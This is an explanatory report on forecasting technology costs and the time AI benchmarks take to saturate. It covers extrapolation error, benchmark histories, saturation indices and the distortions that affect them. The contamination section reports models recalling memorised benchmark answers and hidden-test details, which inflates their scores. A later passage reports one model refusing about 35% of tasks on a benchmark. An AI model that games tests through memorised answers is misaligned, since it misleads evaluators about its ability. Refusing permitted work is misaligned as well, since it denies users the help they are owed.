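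In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Extrapolating a fall of about 10% a year gives a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030. Allowing for correlated shocks, Farmer and Lafond estimate a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price will be no lower than the 2013 price. Assuming independent shocks lowers this estimate to about 1%.

For horizons of up to 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency to forecast too high or too low. Over longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. Errors also shrank as they increased the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend from 4 to 16, which suggests that a technology's pace is fairly stable and that older data improve the forecasts.

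The choice of technologies probably makes these results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

Another test used transistor counts, the subject of Moore's original prediction. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to counts from 1970 to 2014 and then forecast 2014 to 2018. All the later counts were within the forecast's prediction intervals. This was a fairly easy test, because they forecast only four years from 44 years of data.

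### From a level to a date

The formulas so far give the error in a level at a fixed date. To forecast completion, we need the error in the date at which progress reaches a fixed level. Let *d* be the remaining distance on the logarithmic scale. If the forecaster knows the drift, the mean time to finish is

*d*/μ,

and its variance is

*dK*²/μ³.

These are standard results for a random walk in continuous time, and a rough argument explains the variance. The walk should take *d*/μ years to cover the distance *d*, and over that time shocks with a variance of *K*² a year add up to a variance of *dK*²/μ in the level. Dividing an error in level by the pace, μ, converts it to an error in years, which divides the variance by μ².

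For example, the solar figures above, μ = 0.10 and *K* = 0.15, can be used to forecast when the price will halve. The distance *d* is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, so the mean time is 6.9 years. The variance is 0.693 × 0.0225 / 0.001, or about 15.6, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9 years. The distribution has a long tail on the late side. The price has an even chance of halving within about six years, a one in ten chance of halving within three, and a one in ten chance of taking more than twelve. Starting from 2013, the middle 80% of outcomes would run from 2016 to 2025.

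That spread assumes the forecaster knows the drift. With only five observed changes, the standard error of the drift is 0.15/√5, or about 0.067. The mean time would be 21 years if the true drift were one standard error below 0.10, and 4.1 years if it were one standard error above. The error is lopsided because the forecaster divides by the drift, so a drift close to zero makes the mean time very long. If the true drift is zero or negative, the mean time is infinite.

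Having to estimate the drift multiplies the variance of the finishing time by about 1 + *T*/*m*, where *T* is the forecast time remaining and *m* is the time observed so far, as long as the uncertainty in the drift is small compared with the drift itself. Under the linear rule, this factor equals 1/*f*, where *f* is the fraction complete on the logarithmic scale. A forecast made halfway therefore has about twice the variance it would have if the pace were known. At 10%, it has about ten times the variance, or about three times the standard deviation, and the approximation probably understates the variance at that point. This is a statistical reason to distrust forecasts from early progress, even when the pace is steady on average and the finish line stays fixed.

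Alberth's results show that completion can be much harder to forecast than cost. For a type of gas-fired power station, forecasts of the cost of electricity two doublings ahead, or about eight or nine years, were off by at most 18%. But when he used the same curves to estimate how much extra spending would be needed to reach the 1997 price, the estimates were sometimes off by a factor of ten or more. Costs were falling so slowly that a small error in the slope greatly changed the estimate. For Brazilian ethanol, the forecast of the spending needed to compete with petrol was off by more than a factor of ten until the industry had spent about 70% of that amount.

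Faster progress brings the date closer but also tends to be more erratic. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that *K* was roughly 0.02 + 0.76μ. At a known drift of 0.10, the mean time to a tenfold improvement is then 23 years, with a standard deviation of 4.6 years. At a drift of 0.50, close to that of transistors, the mean is 4.6 years and the standard deviation 1.7 years. The faster technology's standard deviation is smaller in years but larger as a share of the mean time (37% compared with 20%).

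### How published forecasts and experts compared

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert forecasts with hindcasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from earlier elicitations, which are structured surveys of specialists' estimates. The researchers generated the hindcasts as if they were forecasting from various past years, then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. Hindsight can influence hindcasts in a way that it can't influence expert forecasts published at the time.

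Overall, the models forecast 2019 costs better than the experts did. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often, and their medians were closer. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs were also generally narrower than the models', so the experts may still be overconfident.

However, both the models and the experts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies, social pressure and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the climate research centre CMCC, the researchers caution that they studied one period and a set of related technologies. If the same policies made solar, wind and batteries cheaper, six forecasts that missed in the same direction are much weaker evidence than six independent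 misses.

Other checks of energy forecasts also found them too pessimistic. Quartz reports that offshore wind costs fell much faster than predicted by any of the several 2014 forecasts that the researcher Ajay Gambhir checked. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as overly pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* finds that traditional energy models overestimated the costs of renewable technologies and underestimated how quickly people would install them.

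Technology forecasts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts were slightly too optimistic, and they cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States that for several decades were too low by about a factor of three. Gambhir (2021) warns that shortages of materials or fundamental limits on efficiency could stop costs from continuing to fall. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress by a standard amount would have helped with solar power but made the nuclear forecasts worse.

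Experts may do better when asked to rate a technology's characteristics instead of predicting its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it needs customising for each site. The researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This check was retrospective, so experts who knew that solar panels had become cheap might have rated them as simpler.

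A good forecast range can also be too wide to be very useful. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time of the forecast, so solar power could end up far cheaper than that or more than twice as expensive.

### What carries over to AI

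These results do not show how accurate a forecast of an AI benchmark will be, because a benchmark score has a ceiling, whereas a unit cost can halve many times before it nears a floor. Converting scores to log-odds or to an estimate of latent ability (a model's capability on a common scale) would remove the upper limit. But progress on those scales may not behave like a random walk with a steady drift, and only hindcasts on AI measures can test whether it does.

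Benchmark scores also behave differently from product prices. A price can rise after it has fallen, but the best score on a benchmark cannot fall. It often stays flat for months and then jumps when a developer releases a new model. This pattern does not resemble the yearly shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model, and a benchmark may be finished before anyone has recorded five yearly changes.

The treatment of error is much more useful. A forecaster can choose a scale, measure how irregular past progress was, and allow separately for future shocks and for error in the estimated pace. If one benchmark has too little history, the forecaster can estimate the noise from others, much as Farmer and Lafond pooled many technologies with short records. They assumed that all the technologies followed the same kind of process at different speeds, which would need to be tested separately for AI.

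In the earlier example, the best score on a benchmark rose from 10% to 20% in six months, and a straight line on log-odds reached 90% after about 26 more months. Two scores give only one change, which isn't enough to estimate how irregular progress is. Suppose similar benchmarks suggest a *K* of 0.4 log-odds units per six months. If the forecaster knew the pace, the standard deviation of the finishing time would be about six months. But the forecaster estimated the pace from a single change of 0.81 units, with a standard error of 0.4. Raising or lowering the pace by one standard error puts the finish 18 or 52 months away, before adding any future shocks.

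The match between Moore's and Wright's laws raises a further problem for AI. Computing power could drive AI progress as cumulative production does in Wright's law. If computing power has grown at a steady rate, trends fitted to calendar time and to computing power will describe past scores about equally well and give nearly the same forecast. The forecasts will diverge only when growth in computing power speeds up or slows down. A time trend's good fit is therefore not evidence that progress would continue at the same pace if spending on AI leveled off.

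## How long have AI benchmarks taken to saturate?

On some benchmarks, models have gone from low scores to nearly perfect ones within months. On others it took six or seven years, and on a few it never happened. The time models needed to get halfway has been a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

### Ten benchmark histories

The table below covers ten benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as complete once models have closed 90% of the gap between the starting level, which is the best score around the time of release, and a perfect score. A perfect score may be unattainable, but a forecaster can specify it in advance.

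Organisers and developers published most of the scores used here for the five oldest benchmarks. The early GPQA Diamond scores are from Epoch AI's runs, and the recent ones are from LLM Reference's *GPQA*. R&D World (2026) collected the SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam scores from developers' documents, and Vellum gives a newer Humanity's Last Exam score. The FrontierMath score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the ARC-AGI-3 score is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

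| Benchmark | Release | Best score at release | Half the gap closed | 90% closed | Latest or highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet competition (naming objects in photographs, five guesses allowed) | 2010 | 72% | 2013 | 2017 | 98% (2017) |
| SuperGLUE (understanding short texts) | May 2019 | 71.5% | Oct 2019 | Not reached | About 91% (2022) |
| ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles on coloured grids) | Nov 2019 | Near 0% | Late 2024 | Dec 2025 | Over 90% |
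| MMLU (multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) | Sept 2020 | 44% | Oct 2022 | Not reached | About 92% (2024) |
| MATH (school competition problems) | Mar 2021 | 7% | Spring 2023 | Mid-2024 | 98% on the hardest problems |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Nov 2023 | 42% | Dec 2024 | By Aug 2026 | 96.4% (Oct 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Aug 2024 | 33% | Dec 2024 | By June 2026 | 95.5% (June 2026) |
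| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions in many fields) | Jan 2025 | Under 10% | By June 2026 | Not reached | 60.9% (Sept 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | Mid-2025 | Under 10% | By Sept 2026 | By Sept 2026 | 98% (Sept 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up (unfamiliar interactive games) | Mar 2026 | Under 1% | Sept 2026 | Not reached | 62.7% (Sept 2026) |

Some of these dates depend on which scores count. SWE-bench Verified reached the halfway point in December 2024 only if we count a score that OpenAI announced for o3 months before releasing the model. The MATH dates include scores from systems that produced many answers to each problem and then picked one. The 98% on MATH's hardest problems is GPT-5's score in a dataset on Hugging Face.

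### Does the first half predict the rest?

Under the linear rule, closing the next 40% of the gap should take four-fifths as long as closing the first 50%. We can check this on the five of the ten benchmarks for which we can date the 50% and 90% milestones separately.

| Benchmark | Months to halfway | Forecast for the next 40% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36 | 29 | 48 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 60 | 48 | About 12 |
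| MATH | 25 | 20 | About 13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 13 | 10 | Up to 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 3 | Up to 18 |

The forecast was too long for two benchmarks and too short for three, with an average error of about 17 months. The first half took from 4 to 60 months. On every benchmark except ImageNet, the next 40% took 12 to 20 months, however long the first half had taken.

A forecaster who ignored the first half and guessed the median for the other four benchmarks would have been off by about 10 months on average. That comparison uses hindsight, because only ImageNet and MATH were complete in late 2024, when models reached halfway on the other three. Guessing the average for ImageNet and MATH would have missed by about 14 months on those three, compared with 20 for the linear rule. Nearly all of that difference comes from ARC-AGI-1, so five benchmarks are too few to show that one method is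 better, though they do suggest that a fast first half doesn't guarantee a fast finish.

On the benchmarks that finished late, a real forecaster would usually have done slightly worse than the table suggests. Scores jump when a new model appears, so the first model past halfway tends to be well past it. OpenAI's o1, the first model past halfway on GPQA Diamond, had closed about 60% of the gap. From that figure, the linear rule would have predicted that the benchmark would finish in less than seven more months, but it took up to 20.

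The result also depends on how we define saturation. If the ceiling is 96.4%, the highest score so far on GPQA Diamond, models needed only about 91% to close 90% of the gap. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports 93.8% in November 2025, 11 months after the halfway point, so the linear rule looks almost perfect. If saturation means reaching expert performance, which Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts at 65%, o1 had already passed it in December 2024.

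SuperGLUE is a more extreme case. Its human baseline is 89.8%, and Google's T5 model scored 88.9% five months after the benchmark's release. That closed more than 90% of the initial gap to the human baseline, but only about 60% of the gap to a perfect score. Models passed the human baseline in early 2021, and the top score then rose by about a point before developers moved on to harder tests.

### Flat starts, jumps and stalls

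ARC-AGI-1 had the longest period of slow early progress. The winner of a public contest solved 20% of the hidden puzzles in 2020, about six months after the benchmark's release, and the best score was still only about a third in mid-2024. Models passed 90% in December 2025. From the 2020 score, the linear rule would have predicted 90% in early 2022, almost four years too early. From the mid-2024 score, it would have predicted 2032, about six years too late.

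Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-1's successors. Arize's *AI Benchmark Deep Dive* reports single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon after its release in spring 2025, and Google reported 45.1% for Gemini 3 Deep Think that November. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months.

Models can improve even while their early scores on a benchmark stay near zero, so a forecaster who looks only at that benchmark may miss progress that shows up on easier tests. Epoch AI explains that benchmarks separate models poorly when scores are near 0% or 100%, because models with very different capabilities get similar results. To rate models within a subject such as mathematics, Epoch AI requires scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

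Progress on Humanity's Last Exam was close to linear for more than a year. Scores started at about 9%, and Google DeepMind reported 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025. Models had therefore closed 14% of the gap to 100% in five months. At that rate, they would have closed half of it by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had passed the halfway point slightly earlier, with a score of 56.8%.

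Progress has since slowed. Without tools, the best score rose from 59.0% in June 2026 to 60.9% in September. With web search and other tools, Mythos Preview had already scored 64.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 65.0%. Scores may have reached a ceiling, or they may jump again after a pause.

Benchmark scores can level off near an apparent ceiling and then rise past it, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. Progress had slowed by February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI found roughly 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks faulty, and if those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%. By June, R&D World's table showed 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Mythos 5. A score of 95.5% means about 22 failures, so Mythos 5 must have passed around 60 or more of the 82 tasks.

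Scores on OSWorld-Verified, the test of computer use, did level off around the same time. Mythos Preview scored 85.4% and the later Mythos 5 scored 85.0%, both well above the human score.

### What larger surveys found

Ten hand-picked benchmarks may not be typical, and two much larger surveys help to check. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They then grouped the histories of best scores by shape. A history had to contain at least five record scores spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark can have several histories if researchers score it in several ways.)

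| Shape of history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat period, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The linear rule suits only benchmarks with steady progress. It would give a completion date that is too early for benchmarks that reach a plateau, and one that is too late for benchmarks that end in a burst, if the forecast is made during the flat period. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single correction would probably fix the rule.

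However, Ott and colleagues had no independent ceilings for most benchmarks, so they measured each improvement as a share of the distance from the first result to the highest one reported. On that scale, every benchmark ends at 100%, even one that researchers abandoned when the best system could do only 40% of the tasks. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a plateau means that systems hit the ceiling, that the technology stalled, or that researchers lost interest.

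Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and measured saturation directly. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, on a test of *n* questions. They first estimate the noise in the difference between the two scores:

noise = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*].

The ordinary formula would divide by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. The index is then

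e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / noise.

The saturation measure equals 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The paper calls a value of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 0.9 or more very high.

For example, the five highest GPQA Diamond scores in LLM Reference's list range from 95.4% to 96.4%. With 198 questions, √*n* is about 14, so the noise is 7.5 percentage points, *R* is 0.13 and the index is 0.98. Dividing by 198 instead of √*n* would reduce the noise to two points and the index to 0.78, but GPQA Diamond would still count as saturated.

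Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, but models hadn't necessarily finished them. Akhtar and colleagues' definition requires scores near the ceiling, but they take the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index depends only on how close the top models' scores are to each other. If the top five models scored between 42% and 50% on a 500-question test, the index would be about 0.75. Some of the 29 may therefore be cases of what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, which can end when a new kind of model arrives. They give ARC-AGI-1 as an example.

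The count of 29 saturated benchmarks also depends on using √*n* for test size. Using the full *n* instead kept the benchmarks in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

#### Age and test size

In a joint analysis of many features, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with larger test sets were less so.

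Part of the effect of size comes from the formula. If a test had 16 times as many questions and the top scores stayed the same, the noise would halve, *R* would double, and an index of 0.70 would fall to 0.24. The lower index reflects a real advantage, since a larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but it doesn't mean that models take longer to master a larger test.

In the raw data, 42.9% of benchmarks released within the previous 24 months were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. The first figure is the survey's best evidence on how long saturation takes. It suggests that top models often have similar scores within two years of a benchmark's release, but the survey covers a single point in time and doesn't record when each benchmark became saturated.

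The survey may also understate the effect of age. Akhtar and colleagues required benchmarks to have an up-to-date leaderboard, and most benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports. An old benchmark that developers stopped reporting because it was saturated would be less likely to qualify.

Age also complicates comparisons between types of benchmark. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also older, averaging 48.9 months against 32.9, so developers had had longer to improve on them. Akhtar and colleagues concluded that age explained most of the difference. Benchmarks with documented faults were also more saturated, and they too were older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9 for the rest. Faults might help models reach similar scores, or people might have had more time to find faults in older benchmarks.

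Citations had no significant association with saturation after allowing for age. Expert-written benchmarks did seem less saturated than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that private test sets, whose questions developers can't see, gave no protection against saturation. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if privacy cut the share of saturated benchmarks from a half to a quarter, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The finding is a good reason not to assume that privacy will keep a benchmark useful, but it doesn't show that privacy has no effect.

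### What distorts the histories

#### Faulty questions

Faulty questions can make a benchmark look further from completion than it is. In May 2026, a month before correcting FrontierMath, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%.

Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and removed 7, leaving 43. If no model could have scored on those 19 problems, the highest possible score before the update was 62%, twice the 31% that GPT-5.2 Pro had achieved in January. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have thought that Tier 4 was less than a third done. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the corrected version, or about 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

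Estimates of the error rate in SWE-bench Verified also rose. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated it at 5–10%. OpenAI later found faults in 16% of all the benchmark's tasks, even though it checked only those that o3 often failed.

#### Contamination

Contamination, where a model's training data includes test material, makes scores rise faster than ability. OpenAI tested for it by giving GPT-5 up to 15 attempts to elicit memorized details of SWE-bench Verified tasks from three other models. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of one official fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task when given only its ID.

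This kind of memory is especially useful on faulty tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores. The later rise to 95.5% might be partly due to memory, but we can't tell from the score how much.

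#### Test conditions

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the testing set-up, so a model can saturate a benchmark on one set-up and fall well short on another. EconoTimes (2026) reports that ARC Prize recorded two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, in which it chooses notes to carry forward, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system.

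Smaller changes in how a test is run also affect scores. Epoch AI lists three GPQA Diamond results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranging from 66% to 80%, probably because the model had different amounts of time to reason. The lowest score is 41% of the way from the starting level to a perfect score, and the highest is 66% of the way. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores improved significantly for models that hadn't changed, so a single trend line through the old and new results would show a false jump in progress.

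Some weak models also score below chance for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of science. Epoch AI recorded 15% for one version of Yi-34B on GPQA Diamond, where guessing should give 25%. Epoch AI explains that a model gets no credit if it doesn't write its answer in the required format. A later model that has learned the format may score higher without knowing more science.

Some set-up choices matter less. Developers have run SWE-bench Verified on between 477 and 500 tasks, but Epoch AI found that leaving out the benchmark's 16 unreliable tasks would lower GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Epoch AI also found that most of the GPQA scores developers reported closely matched those from its independent runs.

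Safety restrictions on what a model may answer could also cause scores on science questions to plateau. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, the system handed about 8% of tasks to an older model, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of tasks on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam.

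#### Retired and unfinished benchmarks

Many benchmarks stop getting new results before they clearly saturate. Only 51% of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from three or more dates. Evaluators also replace benchmarks with harder versions, whose scores can't simply be added to the original's history. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) was reporting results on "HLE-Diamond" instead of the full Humanity's Last Exam.

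Leaving out unfinished benchmarks makes the average completion time too short. On the five benchmarks in the forecast test, models took an average of about 22 months to go from closing half of the gap to closing 90% of it. Models reached halfway on SuperGLUE in 2019 and on MMLU in 2022 but never reached 90% on either. If we include the time from those halfway points to December 2026, the average rises to about 35 months, and it will keep rising. The median rises only from 18 to 20 months.

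Those two benchmarks might not saturate even with more time. Researchers who rechecked MMLU found errors in roughly 6% of its questions, so models might be unable to reach the score of about 94% needed to close 90% of the gap. Developers have also mostly stopped running both tests, so a current model could score higher without anyone recording it.

#### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark builders often choose questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded candidate questions that leading models answered correctly. This lowers the starting score, so some of the early improvement may not reflect greater ability.

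Suppose someone building a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. The builder runs the model once and keeps the roughly 500 questions it got wrong, so the model's starting score on the new benchmark is zero. If the builder runs the same model again, it will get about 250 right, and the benchmark will appear half finished without any progress in AI.

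Real questions vary in difficulty and builders usually test several models, so the effect should be much smaller than this. But it can still make progress in the first few months look too fast, and a forecaster using the linear rule would estimate the pace from those months.

Benchmark builders who want to see progress soon tend to pick tasks that are nearly within models' reach, and models may finish these quickly. This partly explains why recent benchmarks have saturated quickly, and it makes their saturation times a weaker guide to how soon models will master tasks that weren't chosen with current models in mind.

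## Do a benchmark's early scores predict when it will be completed?

Raw percentage scores seldom rise in a straight line, which is one reason the linear rule did badly on past benchmarks. Forecasters have instead assumed that scores follow an S-curve and looked for a related quantity that rises steadily. Some use the log-odds of the score. Others use computing power or results on other tests, or estimate each model's general ability from many benchmarks and extrapolate that.

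### Extrapolating one benchmark's log-odds

The simplest forecast uses only the benchmark's own past scores. The forecaster lists each record score with its date, corrects it for guessing and any known ceiling, and converts it to log-odds. They then fit a straight line to these points and find the date when it reaches +2.20, the log-odds of a corrected score of 90%. They use only record scores because a weak model released later doesn't show how good the best models are.

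We can test this on four of the benchmark histories described earlier. Each forecast uses only the starting score and the time models took to close half the gap between that score and a perfect one. It predicts how many more months they would need to close 90% of the gap.

| Benchmark | Months to halfway | Forecast from raw scores | Forecast from log-odds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36 | 29 | 72 | 48 |
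| MATH | 25 | 20 | 20 | About 13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 13 | 10 | 16 | Up to 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 3 | 6 | Up to 18 |

Using log-odds reduces the average error only slightly, from about 13 months to about 12. It helps on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, where progress slowed near the end, though the SWE-bench Verified forecast is still a year too early. On ImageNet, it overcorrects.

ARC-AGI-1 isn't in the table because it started near 0%, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. A forecaster would have to substitute a small positive score. A starting score of 1% gives a forecast of 29 months from the halfway point to 90%, and 0.1% gives 19 months. It actually took about 12. The forecaster couldn't have chosen between the two starting scores based on what models could do, since both mean that models could solve almost none of the puzzles.

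### Predicting scores from computing power or other benchmarks

Benchmark scores may track training compute more closely than they track time. A forecaster can therefore fit an S-curve to past scores against the logarithm of training compute, estimate how much compute the next leading models will use, and read their predicted scores off the curve.

Developers often train a small model on more data than is most efficient for training, because small models are cheaper to run. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each model's actual training compute with the smallest amount that could have produced a model equally good at predicting text.

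David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) tested the approach on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. As Pimpale and colleagues summarise it, Owen could predict the aggregate score from compute but not the scores on individual tasks. This makes sense if models fail a task completely over a wide range of compute and then learn it quickly. They learn different tasks at different amounts of compute, so the average rises smoothly even when individual scores jump. Other things being equal, a forecast for a broad benchmark should therefore be more reliable than one for a narrow benchmark. The scoring rule also causes some of the suddenness, because the same ability can jump on one measure and rise smoothly on another.

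Compute has become harder to use in forecasts since then. Most leading developers no longer publish how much they use, and figures for the main training run leave out later training and the computation a model uses while answering. Both have become important since OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

Results on other tests avoid this problem. Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One was the first principal component of several benchmarks, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. In earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, it captured about 80% of that variation. The other was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' responses. A model's rating rises when it wins, especially against a strong opponent.

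With either measure, the forecaster first fits a straight line to the leading models' ability over time, then fits an S-curve that converts ability into a score on the target benchmark. The forecaster can fit the S-curve to every model with a score, not only the record-holders, so it draws on much more data than a line through one benchmark's records.

The principal component stops rising when the benchmarks in it saturate. Elo ratings have no such limit, but they depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a rating of 1,400 could mean something different in two years.

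### Estimating latent ability across many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues' Rosetta Stone method estimates each model's capability *C* and each benchmark's difficulty *D* together, using the formula given earlier, score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)). A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*, and α is the slope of the benchmark's curve. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method can find the values that best fit all the scores. Two models can then be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

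Epoch AI maintains a version of this called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Epoch AI refits the index when new results come in, which can slightly change the values of older models. A proper hindcast therefore has to refit the index using only the data available at the time.

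#### Why some benchmarks go from 10% to 90% quickly

Scores of 10% and 90% are 4.39 log-odds units apart, so capability has to rise by

4.39 / α

to take a benchmark from one to the other. If capability grows by *g* units a year, that takes 4.39/(α*g*) years.

How steeply a benchmark's score rises with capability depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If a model solves every task below its capability level and fails every harder one, its score is the share of tasks below that level. It scores 10% when its capability matches the 10th percentile of task difficulty, and 90% when it matches the 90th. If the tasks are all about equally hard, these two levels are close together, and one or two new models can raise the score from 10% to 90%.

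The formula is exact for this imaginary model if the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of 1.81/α. Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models improve by 0.55 units a year. At that pace, scores take 1.1 years to rise from 10% to 90% on a benchmark whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.25 units, and 4.4 years if the standard deviation is 1 unit. Real models sometimes fail tasks they can do and pass ones they usually can't, which makes the curve even flatter.

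#### Why scores near zero say little

An S-curve is almost flat at the bottom. Its slope at a score *p* is α*p*(1 − *p*), so the same gain in capability raises a score of 2% only about a thirteenth as much as it raises a score of 50%.

A forecaster also can't tell from a low score whether the benchmark is much too hard with a shallow curve or slightly too hard with a steep one. From a score of 2% (log-odds of −3.89), models improving at the usual pace would need about 5.5 years to reach 90% if the slope α is 2, but less than two years if it is 6. To find the slope, the forecaster needs scores from models with different capabilities, but any weaker models will also have scored close to zero.

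Ho and colleagues thought their estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high because few models had done well on them. FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of the hardest benchmarks in their ranking at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 the best model had scored 98% on it. That fits their suspicion, although Epoch AI's corrections to faulty problems also made high scores easier to reach.

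One remedy is to compare models' failures. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as drawing a floor plan or making an animated advertisement. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 0.8% of them to a professional standard and an agent called Manus completed 2.5%, a difference of four projects. The researchers also had people compare pairs of agents' attempts and choose the one closer to what the client wanted. On the resulting Elo scale, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 411, which implies that Manus would win about 64% of their comparisons. Newer models also generally ranked higher, which showed steady progress that was barely visible in the success rates.

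#### Turning ability back into a score

A forecaster can predict a benchmark's future scores by extrapolating *C* and putting the result into the formula. For example, GPT-5 had an estimated capability of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 3.5 and a slope of 3, it should score about 7%. A score of 90% needs a capability of 4.23, which is 2.9 years away if capability grows by 0.55 units a year. The 95% confidence interval for that pace, 0.45 to 0.67, gives a range of 2.4 to 3.5 years. This range is too narrow because it treats the difficulty and slope as known and assumes that the pace won't change.

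It also assumes that one number describes a model well enough. Ho and colleagues' formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's, probably because Anthropic had concentrated more on programming. A forecast can therefore be right about general ability but wrong about when a specialised model will complete the benchmark.

Even so, combining benchmarks seems to work better than relying on one. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict models' time horizons (the length of task a model can complete), and accounted for 85% of the variation. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to test, the median was 62%. GPQA Diamond accounted for 75% and FrontierMath for 97%, though the FrontierMath result is based on only about ten models. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average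 time horizon for every model.

Even the most generally capable model may not be good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How large the errors have been

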